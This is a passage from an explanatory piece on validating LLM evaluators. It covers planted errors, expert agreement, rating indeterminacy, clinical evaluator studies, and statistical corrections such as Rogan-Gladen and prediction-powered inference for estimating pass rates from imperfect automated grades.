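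Some apparent false alarms turn out to be correct. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM evaluators in healthcare, describes an evaluator that caught inaccuracies human reviewers had missed, including medications that were not for asthma.

The review also describes a study in which Diekmann and colleagues collected three expert ratings for each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Five evaluator models averaged 97.6% accuracy in judging whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus. But the experts rarely used the most severe categories, so an evaluator that approved everything might have scored almost as well. Diekmann and colleagues then wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted the consensus. The models flagged all but one, a subtle misstatement about how Kyasanur Forest disease spreads. This result is much better evidence that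 the models can detect wrong answers than their accuracy on the other 1,080. Mixing similar answers into the experts' batch would give a detection rate for the experts to compare with the models'.

If the experts' detection rate is low, the developer can give them more time, the source documents or a checklist of likely errors. The developer can also combine raters. Two experts who each catch 70% of errors independently will catch 91% between them (1 − 0.3²), although the gain is smaller if they find the same errors difficult. When every expert accepts a planted error, the developer should check that it really is an error against a factual standard, such as the licensed maximum dose, rather than another opinion.

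The experts' detection rate also depends on the kind of error planted. Pharmacists who catch every tenfold overdose may still overlook a missing warning, so the developer should record their results by error type, as with the evaluator's.

### Approving a grade and giving one

In many validation studies, experts see the evaluator's verdict and say whether they agree. This is quicker than having them rate independently, but it can give a much more favourable result.

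*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used both methods with the same people. Its benchmark has 615 questions from business school cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's solution. To validate the grades, three annotators with experience of grading in business schools first read the question and the instructor's solution, wrote their own checklist, and used it to score the AI's answer. They saw the automated checklist and grade only after scoring, and then said whether each was acceptable.

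| Ten answers, each graded by all three annotators | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between human and automated scores, assigned independently | 0.54 |
| Human and automated scores within 10 percentage points | 40% |
| Automated grade rated acceptable or mainly acceptable afterwards | 96% |
| Automated score preferred to the annotator's own, or judged equivalent | 74% |

Patel and colleagues found that their annotators' scores differed from the automated ones by more than ten points in 60% of cases, yet the same annotators then approved almost every automated grade. If the researchers had asked only for approval, the evaluator would have looked nearly perfect.

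The annotators may have had good reasons to change their minds. The automated checklist came from the instructor's solution and could have reminded them of points they had left out. Annotators of the Universal Verifier's web tasks also revised some judgements after reading its reasoning, mostly because they had overlooked a failure. But people may also defer to a grade once they have seen it, or approve any grade that seems defensible. A developer could test for this by including some deliberately wrong grades with plausible explanations and counting how many the experts approve.

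Patel and colleagues say that their results don't establish exact agreement, and claim only that the grades are suitable for comparing models. Even this weaker claim is based on ten answers. If the correlation comes from 30 pairs of scores, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.75, and the true uncertainty is greater because the scores are not independent. The automated scores also averaged 6.4 points higher than the annotators'. That may not affect a ranking, but it matters for the claim that the best model earned 88% of the available marks.

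The experts who checked the records of AI agents in science also reviewed labels that a model had already assigned. Agreement would probably have been lower if they had labelled the records independently.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Annotators' scores for one of the business answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Such disagreement doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which the criteria allow several interpretations and a rater could consider more than one rating correct. For example, a pharmacist might think that a slightly optimistic sentence about headaches could reasonably pass or fail.

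Most rating forms require a single answer, so a pharmacist who is unsure between ratings has to pick one, and the form doesn't record the doubt. An evaluator may pick a different one. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking for a "response set", which is every rating the expert considers reasonable.

This can change the choice of evaluator. Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 leaflets are clearly acceptable, 10 are clearly unacceptable, and 20 could reasonably go either way. When the experts have to choose, they pass all 20. Evaluators C and D both pass the 70 clearly acceptable leaflets. C also passes the 20 borderline ones and rejects 6 of the 10 clearly unacceptable ones. D rejects all 20 borderline leaflets and 8 of the 10 clearly unacceptable ones.

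| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with forced choices | 96% | 78% |
| Youden's *J* with forced choices | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Verdicts within the experts' response sets | 96% | 98% |
| Youden's *J* on the 80 clear leaflets | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Forced choices favour C, even though D is better at catching clear failures. Using *J* instead of agreement doesn't solve this problem, because 20 debatable rejections count as false alarms when the experts rate generously.

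Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Evaluators chosen by the standard method, which uses forced-choice ratings, performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. That is the largest gap they report, so using response sets may help less on other tasks. They attribute the gap to differences in how people and models choose a rating when more than one seems reasonable.

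With response sets, an evaluator can't be wrong about an output for which the expert has ticked both "pass" and "fail". If experts do this whenever an output is difficult, the validation will test the evaluator only on the easy ones. The developer should therefore report how many outputs received both ratings. The rubric should also state what the evaluator should do with such outputs in practice.

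*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* handled disagreement more crudely when it validated its evaluator, which judged whether a predicted diagnosis matched the real one. Two clinicians rated each case, and the evaluator agreed with at least one of them 95.6% of the time and with both 70.7% of the time. The difference, about 25%, is the share of cases on which the clinicians disagreed. Any verdict on those cases would match one of the clinicians, so a coin flip would have agreed with at least one clinician about 62% of the time overall. When the clinicians agreed with each other, the evaluator matched them about 94% of the time, which is a more useful figure than either published one.

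Accepting the evaluator's verdict because one of two clinicians shares it is also riskier than using response sets. If one clinician spots an error and the other misses it, an evaluator that also misses it will be counted as correct.

### Two studies of clinical evaluators

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about evaluators in medicine. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* concluded that its evaluator closely reproduced physicians' assessments. The evaluator checked a chatbot's replies to 1,285 messages from 112 surgical patients. Two physicians had already classified each reply without seeing each other's ratings. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The researchers had developed the evaluator's prompt on 132 invented questions and did not change it afterwards.

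The evaluator and the physicians chose the same category, out of four, in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures are informative because the physicians found 357 of the 1,285 replies (28%) incorrect, so an evaluator that accepted every reply would have been right about only 72% of them. The actual evaluator rejected 322 of the 357 incorrect replies and 50 of the 928 correct ones, so *d* was 90.2%, *f* was 5.4%, and *J* was about 0.85.

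If only 5% of the replies had been incorrect, the same error rates would have given a kappa of about 0.59 and slightly lower agreement than accepting every reply.

The researchers reviewed the 50 replies that the physicians had accepted but the evaluator had rejected, and concluded that the evaluator had mostly applied a stricter standard. It had rejected 25 as incomplete or not specific enough, and 10 for sending the patient to emergency services too readily or too generically. But the physicians' own rubric counted incomplete answers and unnecessary emergency referrals as failures, so the physicians may have been too lenient on some of these replies. If all 35 rejections were right, the false alarm rate would fall to 1.7%, but the detection rate would rise only to 91.1%.

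This review couldn't reveal failures among the 878 replies that both the physicians and the evaluator had accepted. If a fresh physician had reviewed 100 of these and found no errors, the full group could still have contained about 30, and *d* could have been as low as 83%. Shared oversights are a particular concern when the evaluator and the chatbot use the same model, as they did here (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

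*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, on German clinical texts and concluded that evaluators were not a safe substitute for experts. Replacing the experts with a well-performing evaluator changed 57.2% of the ratings on individual criteria and the winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts. The first figure sounds worse than it is, because even a one-step difference on the scale counted as a change. The evaluator's tendency to score too high is more worrying. For accuracy, the share of report summaries it scored too high was 64 percentage points larger than the share it scored too low.

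In a pass-or-fail test, the models looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. They detected between 13% and 90% of the major and critical errors that clinicians had marked, depending on the model and prompt. The configuration with the highest detection rate missed about 10% of these errors (95% interval 5% to 18%). It also had the lowest agreement with the experts, with an AC1 of 0.52 compared with a median of about 0.84. Pakull and colleagues attribute this low AC1 to frequent false alarms. For this test, the researchers chose by detection rate alone, which ignores false alarms, but choosing by AC1 would have ruled out the configuration that caught the most errors.

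The best evaluators in both studies detected about 90% of the errors that clinicians had marked, so the studies differ mainly in false alarms and in the other rating tasks. The surgical evaluator had the relevant medical guidance and followed the same decision steps as the physicians, which may have helped. But detailed rules don't always help. In the German study, they made rating-scale scores less accurate for every model, although they improved error detection for most.

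Pakull and colleagues also report that the evaluators' ratings diverged most from the experts' when the experts were unanimous. This is partly because their measure compares the evaluator's ratings with the spread of expert ratings, and a single rating fits more easily within a wide spread than a narrow one. The evaluators' average distance from the experts' median score was slightly smaller when the experts agreed more. Their advice to report results separately by level of expert agreement is still sound, but when nearly all ratings are positive, most unanimous cases are acceptances, so results for unanimous rejections need to be reported separately.

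### Agreement between experts as a standard

Researchers often judge an evaluator by whether it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with one another. Pakull and colleagues set their thresholds this way, and Patel and colleagues report that 46.7% of pairs of human scores were within ten points of each other, not much more than the 40% of pairs with one human and one automated score. An evaluator that accepts everything can meet this standard if the experts rarely reject anything, so the standard can be too weak, even though it seems unfair to demand more of an evaluator than of a person.

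Suppose two experts each reject 10 of 200 outputs and have 4 rejections in common. They disagree on 12 outputs, so they agree on 94%. Evaluator A, which accepts everything, disagrees with each expert on 10 outputs and so agrees with each on 95%. It appears to agree with the experts more than they agree with each other.

More generally, let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the shares of outputs that the two experts reject, and let *b* be the share that both reject. The experts disagree on *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 2*b* of the outputs, while A disagrees with them on (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ 2 on average. A therefore does better than the experts whenever

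*b* < (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ 4

An evaluator that accepts every case agrees with each of two equally strict experts more often than they agree with each other whenever the experts share fewer than half of their rejections. The clinicians who rated the same 200 triage cases shared no rejections. They agreed on acceptability about 91% of the time, while an evaluator that accepted every case would have agreed with them about 95% of the time on average.

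A second difficulty arises when researchers compare the evaluator with a consensus of experts but compare the experts with one another. Genovese and colleagues' system, VeriFact, checks statements in hospital summaries against patients' records. On whole sentences, it agreed with the clinicians' consensus 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another 66.6% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the kind of text. Some gap would appear even if VeriFact were no better than one clinician. If two clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make independent errors, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If the consensus is always correct, an evaluator that is also right 90% of the time agrees with it 90% of the time and so looks eight points better. For a fair comparison, the developer can set one expert aside and measure both that expert and the evaluator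 against the consensus of the others.

When rejections are rare, developers should also directly compare which outputs the evaluator and the experts rejected. In the example with 4 shared rejections, the second expert rejected 40% of the outputs that the first rejected, and A rejected none of them. Giving the evaluator and the experts the same planted errors makes the comparison clearer, because the correct answers are known.

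Even then, matching the experts may not be good enough. If the pharmacists catch only half of the overdoses, an evaluator that does equally well will also miss half.

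## What can be reported when the evaluator's error rates are uncertain?

Developers use an evaluator's verdicts to estimate a system's pass rate, to compare systems, and to catch individual failures. If the evaluator's detection rate is poorly measured, what they can claim depends on the use.

### Correcting a pass rate

Let *t* be a system's true pass rate, the share of its outputs that are acceptable, and let *p* be the share that the evaluator accepts. The evaluator accepts a good output with probability 1 − *f* and a bad one with probability 1 − *d*, so

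*p* = *t*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *d*)

Evaluator B accepts 94.7% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. If 95% of a system's outputs are good, B accepts 92% of all outputs, which understates the pass rate by 3 points. If only 70% are good, B accepts 78.3%, which overstates it by 8 points. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel when the true pass rate is *t* = (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of bad outputs the evaluator rejects and *f* is the share of good outputs it rejects. For B, *t* is 88%, so its raw figure is too low when the true pass rate is above 88% and too high when it is below.

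Collecting the terms in *t* gives *p* = (1 − *d*) + *t*(*d* − *f*), and therefore

*t* = (*p* + *d* − 1) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the worse system, it gives (0.783 + 0.6 − 1) ÷ 0.547 = 0.70, which is the true rate. Like the regression that Jain and colleagues used on student feedback, it corrects only the overall rate.

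### How precise the corrected rate is

The correction treats *d* and *f* as known, but the developer has only estimates of them. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *d*(1 − *d*) ÷ *m*₀ + *t*² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*d* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of outputs that only the evaluator has graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that experts have labelled. Grading more outputs with the evaluator shrinks the first term towards zero but has no effect on the other two.

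Suppose B grades an unlimited number of outputs from a system with a true pass rate of 95%, and its error rates come from the usual 200 expert labels, 10 bad and 190 good. The calculation is as follows.

1. The uncertainty in *d* contributes 0.05² × 0.24 ÷ 10 = 0.00006.
2. The uncertainty in *f* contributes 0.95² × 0.05 ÷ 190 = 0.00024.
3. Dividing the sum by 0.547² gives a variance of 0.00099, and a standard error of 3.1 points.
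4. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 3.1, or about 6 points either way.

If the 200 labelled outputs are a random sample from this system, the experts' ratings alone give an estimate of 95% with a margin of about 3 percentage points, which is better than the estimate that uses the evaluator.

For the system with a pass rate of 70%, the margin grows to about 17 points, and 94% of the variance comes from *d*. The formula multiplies the uncertainty in *d* by the failure rate, so ten labelled failures that may be enough for a good system are far too few once it gets worse. Experts could achieve the same margin by labelling 28 of the worse system's outputs.

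The figure of 17 points is rough because the formula relies on a normal approximation that works poorly with ten failures. Lee and colleagues adjust for small samples by adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each class of labels, which gives an interval of about 48% to 82% for this system. A more cautious developer can calculate the pass rate for every detection rate in the exact interval for *d* (26% to 88%), which gives a range of 21% to 80%.

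### When the detection rate is wrong

Suppose the developer avoids the small sample by testing B on 60 constructed errors, and B catches 54. The estimate of *d* is now 90%, but B still catches only 60% of real failures. The corrected pass rate for the worse system is then 81%, with a margin of 3.5 points, when the true rate is 70%. The constructed errors make the estimate look far more precise, but it is 11 points too high.

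It is safer to report the corrected rate for several detection rates.

| Assumed *d* | True pass rate if B accepts 92% | True pass rate if B accepts 78.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (lowest rate compatible with 6 of 10) | 87% | 21% |
| 60% (measured on real failures) | 95% | 70% |
| 90% (measured on constructed errors) | 97% | 81% |
| 100% (perfect detection) | 97% | 83% |

The last row is useful when *d* is completely unknown. No evaluator can detect more than 100% of failures, so the true pass rate is at most *p* ÷ (1 − *f*). The developer needs only the false alarm rate to calculate this bound, and can estimate it from a set with no bad outputs. For the worse system, the developer could report that at most 83% of its outputs are acceptable, or 87% after allowing for the uncertainty in *f*. This assumes that B's false alarm rate is the same on the new system. There is no comparable lower bound,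 so the developer can't use a set without failures to show that a system is good.

### Corrected rates below zero

The correction can also produce a negative failure rate, which is impossible. If *y* is the share of outputs that the evaluator rejects, the corrected failure rate is (*y* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*), which is negative whenever *y* is less than the measured false alarm rate, *f*.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) studied how often four language models recommend films, toys and businesses that aren't in a given catalogue. An evaluator looked for each title among similar catalogue entries, and a person labelled 201 titles to check the evaluator. On the film catalogue, the evaluator rejected between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's titles. After correction for the evaluator's errors, three of the four rates were below zero. Ravikumar attributed this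 to the detection rate, which was estimated from only three labelled titles from outside the catalogue, and kept the raw rates as the main result.

Keeping the raw rates was reasonable, but the published figures suggest that the false alarm rate was the cause. They imply that the evaluator correctly rejected all three titles outside the catalogue and wrongly rejected one of the 40 in it. That mistake makes *f* 2.5%, which is higher than the raw rejection rate for three of the models.

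The sample also had verification bias, because Ravikumar selected titles partly by the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator rejected 4 of the 43 labelled films, or 9%, a far higher share than in the full set. I calculate roughly that weighting the sample to correct for this would lower *f* to about 0.4% and make all four corrected rates positive.

Ravikumar chose between evaluators by net bias, the difference between the share of titles that an evaluator accepted and the share that the annotator accepted. The chosen evaluator made 8 wrong acceptances and 16 wrong rejections, which largely cancelled out, leaving a bias of −4 points. Net bias is a sensible criterion for publishing one rate for one set of outputs, but the errors may not cancel on a different set. For example, B's bias is −3 points for the good system and +8 for the worse one.

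### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating *d* and *f*. It adds the average difference between the experts' and the evaluator's ratings on the labelled sample to the evaluator's pass rate on the large set. In the running example, the experts accepted 95% of the sample and B accepted 92%, so the method adds 3 points to B's pass rate on the large set.

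A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the experts' pass rate instead:

*t* = experts' pass rate + *λ* × (*p* on the large set − *p* on the labelled sample)

The weight *λ* is smaller for a less informative evaluator. The best value for B is about 0.35.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect evaluator that beats chance. The tuned version of PPI does at least as well as PPI, and no other standard method does better on pass-or-fail ratings. They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned version and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is almost the whole range from 0 to 1. But the 41 to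 49 human votes in each labelled sample would have given an interval about 0.25 wide on their own, so the evaluators added little or nothing.

Besides precision, a developer may care about reusing the old expert labels on a new system. The table compares the methods for B, again with unlimited verdicts.

| Method | Margin for the system with 95% good outputs | Average estimate for the system with 70%, using the old labels |
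|---|---|---|
| 200 expert labels alone | 3.0 points | 95% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6.2 points | 70% |
| PPI | 3.6 points | 81% |
| PPI++ | 2.7 points | 90% |

PPI++ is the most precise on the system that the experts labelled, but badly wrong on the new one. Lee and colleagues explain that PPI assumes the average difference between expert and evaluator stays the same, but that difference changes with the pass rate. Rogan-Gladen assumes only that *d* and *f* stay the same. This weaker assumption can still fail. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, found that evaluators catch more of the errors made by weaker systems. For a new system, it is usually best to label a fresh sample of its outputs and use the tuned method.

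### Limiting the error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a compromise for small samples. The method finds the failure rate, *d* and *f* that together best fit the expert labels and the evaluator's verdicts, but it restricts *d* and *f* to limited ranges. By default, these are 75% credible intervals, which contain the most plausible values given the labelled data. For B, with six detections out of ten, *d* would have to lie between about 42% and 74%.

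The limits prevent extreme estimates but introduce some bias when the true rate lies outside them. The paper reports a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. The version that groups outputs by confidence had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative. These reductions correspond to root mean squared errors up to about 5% and 16% smaller.

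Those gains are useful, but the limits come from the same labelled outputs as the estimates, so they add no information about *d*. Setting narrower limits from constructed errors could exclude the true detection rate, as limits of 85% to 95% would for B.

### How many expert labels an evaluator can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on what any unbiased method of this kind can achieve with pass-or-fail verdicts. If the evaluator agrees with the experts no more often than the system passes, its verdicts can at most halve the number of expert labels needed for the same precision, however many outputs it grades. Many evaluators of good systems meet this condition. When 95% of outputs are acceptable, the limit applies to any evaluator that agrees with the experts 95% of the time or less, which includes both evaluator A (95%)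 and evaluator B (93%).

The actual saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the experts' ratings and the evaluator's:

largest possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

For B, *ρ*² is 0.19 and the gain is 1.24. With unlimited verdicts from B, 200 expert labels are equivalent to about 248 expert labels alone. An evaluator that detected the same 60% of failures with no false alarms would make them equivalent to about 485.

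Dorner and colleagues found gains below two in nearly all their tests on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The exception was when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the evaluator's confidence instead of a binary verdict helped somewhat. The models in these tests are now old, but the proof depends only on how the evaluator's agreement compares with the pass rate. A newer evaluator can do better if judging an output is much easier than producing it.

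Lee and colleagues asked when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the expert labels directly. Even with unlimited verdicts from an evaluator that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad outputs, the correction is better only if the true pass rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven evaluators they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat the labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

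The same problem affects claims that a failure rate is below some limit. Feng and colleagues designed a test for such claims, which requires a lower rejection rate when *d* and *f* are uncertain. Suppose the limit is 10%. If B's error rates were known exactly, it would reject 10.7% of the outputs of a system with exactly 10% failures. To allow for the uncertainty from 200 labels, the test requires B to reject less than about 7.2%. B rejects 8% of the good system's outputs, so the system fails the test even though only 5% of its outputs are bad. It would have passed on the expert labels alone, since finding only 10 failures among 200 outputs is very unlikely when the true rate is 10%.

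### Comparing two systems

A discriminative evaluator ranks two systems correctly on average if its error rates are the same on both, but the rates may differ. Suppose two systems have the same 95% pass rate, but the second writes longer answers and B wrongly rejects 10% of its good outputs instead of 5.3%. B then accepts 92% of the first system's outputs and 87.5% of the second's, a false gap of 4.5 points. If the false alarm rates were equal but B detected 90% of the second system's failures and 60% of the first's, the false gap would be only 1.5 points. When both systems are good, the false alarm rate is therefore more important to check, and the developer can measure it for each system on ordinary acceptable outputs.

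Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined error rates that differ between conditions. The study compared how often six models made unsupported claims under different prompts when asked about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. A scorer that combined rules with a language model flagged those claims. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, its F1 was 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Those two rates come from only 38 and 21 answers, and a test across all six prompts found no significant difference.

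Crayton then compared the scorer with a reference rater on 300 matched cases, each pairing one model with one question, under several prompts. A prompt expressing certainty produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one when measured with the scorer, but only 2.3 points more when measured with the reference rater (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8). With the reference rater, the difference in a second comparison shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0, and the difference in a third hardly changed. The reference rater was itself a language model, so these results don't establish which figures are right, although a second model also gave 2.3 points for the first difference.

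Correcting the scores separately for each prompt reduced the 11.3-point difference to 3.2, but the result was inconclusive. The interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 because each prompt had only 48 answers for estimating the error rates. Crayton recommends labelling the same cases under both conditions and checking the difference directly. For two chatbots, experts would rate both systems' answers to the same questions, and the developer would check whether the gap in the experts' ratings matched the gap in the evaluator's.

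Using one set of error rates to correct two systems can reverse the result of comparing them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions. In biology, one evaluator had a Youden's *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In one of the study's comparisons, correcting both models with the same error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by *J*, so the same mismatch causes a larger error when the evaluator is weak.

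Fiedler advises developers to report *J* for each system and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. This is good advice but hard to follow when failures are rare. With ten failures from each system and detection rates near 60%, the margin of error on the difference in *J* would be more than 40 points, so the check would detect only the largest mismatches.

### Catching individual failures

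A developer who wants to find and fix bad outputs needs to know how often a rejection is right. If *x* is the share of outputs that are bad,

share of rejections that are right = *d* × *x* ÷ (*d* × *x* + *f* × (1 − *x*))

Medical researchers call this the positive predictive value. For B it is 37.5% when 5% of outputs are bad, since 6 of its 16 rejections are right. If the system improves until only 1% of outputs are bad, the value falls to about 10%, and at 0.1% it is about 1%. B's error rates haven't changed, but there are far fewer bad outputs to catch and about as many good ones to reject by mistake. For half of its rejections to be right at a 1% failure rate, B would need a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. The developer can estimate the share of rejections that are correct without knowing *d*, by having experts review a random sample of them.

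The educational software company MagicSchool ran into this problem with the evaluators that check its AI tools for schools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of them, each looking for one kind of fault, such as a factual error or a mishandled disclosure of self-harm. Over six months, the company's evaluators flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined the flags and failed to confirm 94% of them. Some of those unconfirmed flags may still have been correct, since the second model may also have missed real faults. On another occasion, a vendor's upgrade of the underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not changed.

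Running many evaluators on each output increases the chance of a false alarm. If 21 evaluators each had a false alarm rate of 1% and made independent errors, about 19% of faultless outputs would receive at least one flag.

Rohlfs and colleagues rewrote the rubrics so that only clear failures counted, chose a model for each evaluator, and ran most evaluators several times on the same output. An output failed only if every run rejected it. They measured the effect of these changes using ordinary answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2,482 synthetic requests designed to be difficult.

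| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 48.9% |

About one in two flags was now a real failure, up from one in 167. The researchers had judged many of the earlier flags with fixed rules and read all the later ones by hand, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large change. They also chose the new settings using the same 2,482 requests, so the improvement may be smaller on new requests.

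Requiring every run to reject an output can also miss real failures. If a single run catches 80% of failures and the runs are independent, all five runs will reject only 0.8⁵ = 33% of them. Repeated runs of one model tend to agree, so the loss is probably smaller. The number of confirmed failures rose, which suggests that the other changes more than offset this loss on these requests. But nobody labelled the outputs the evaluators accepted, so the detection rate is unknown.

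As a safeguard, Rohlfs and colleagues assembled 570 synthetic examples of severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. In one, a student mentions self-harm in an essay and the AI comments only on the writing. For the most serious categories, the team discarded any new rubric that missed one of its examples. The final evaluators caught all 570, whereas some earlier ones had caught as few as 73%. The exact 95% interval for the true detection rate has a lower bound of 73.5% for the evaluator with 12 examples and 95.4% for the one with 79.

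Those bounds apply only to failures as obvious as the ones in the set. Rohlfs and colleagues left out borderline cases and, for most categories, any example on which people and language models disagreed, which removed many of the failures an evaluator would be likely to miss. They also used the examples to choose the final settings. So they describe the result as a check that severe failures still trigger a flag, and don't claim that their evaluators catch every failure in production.
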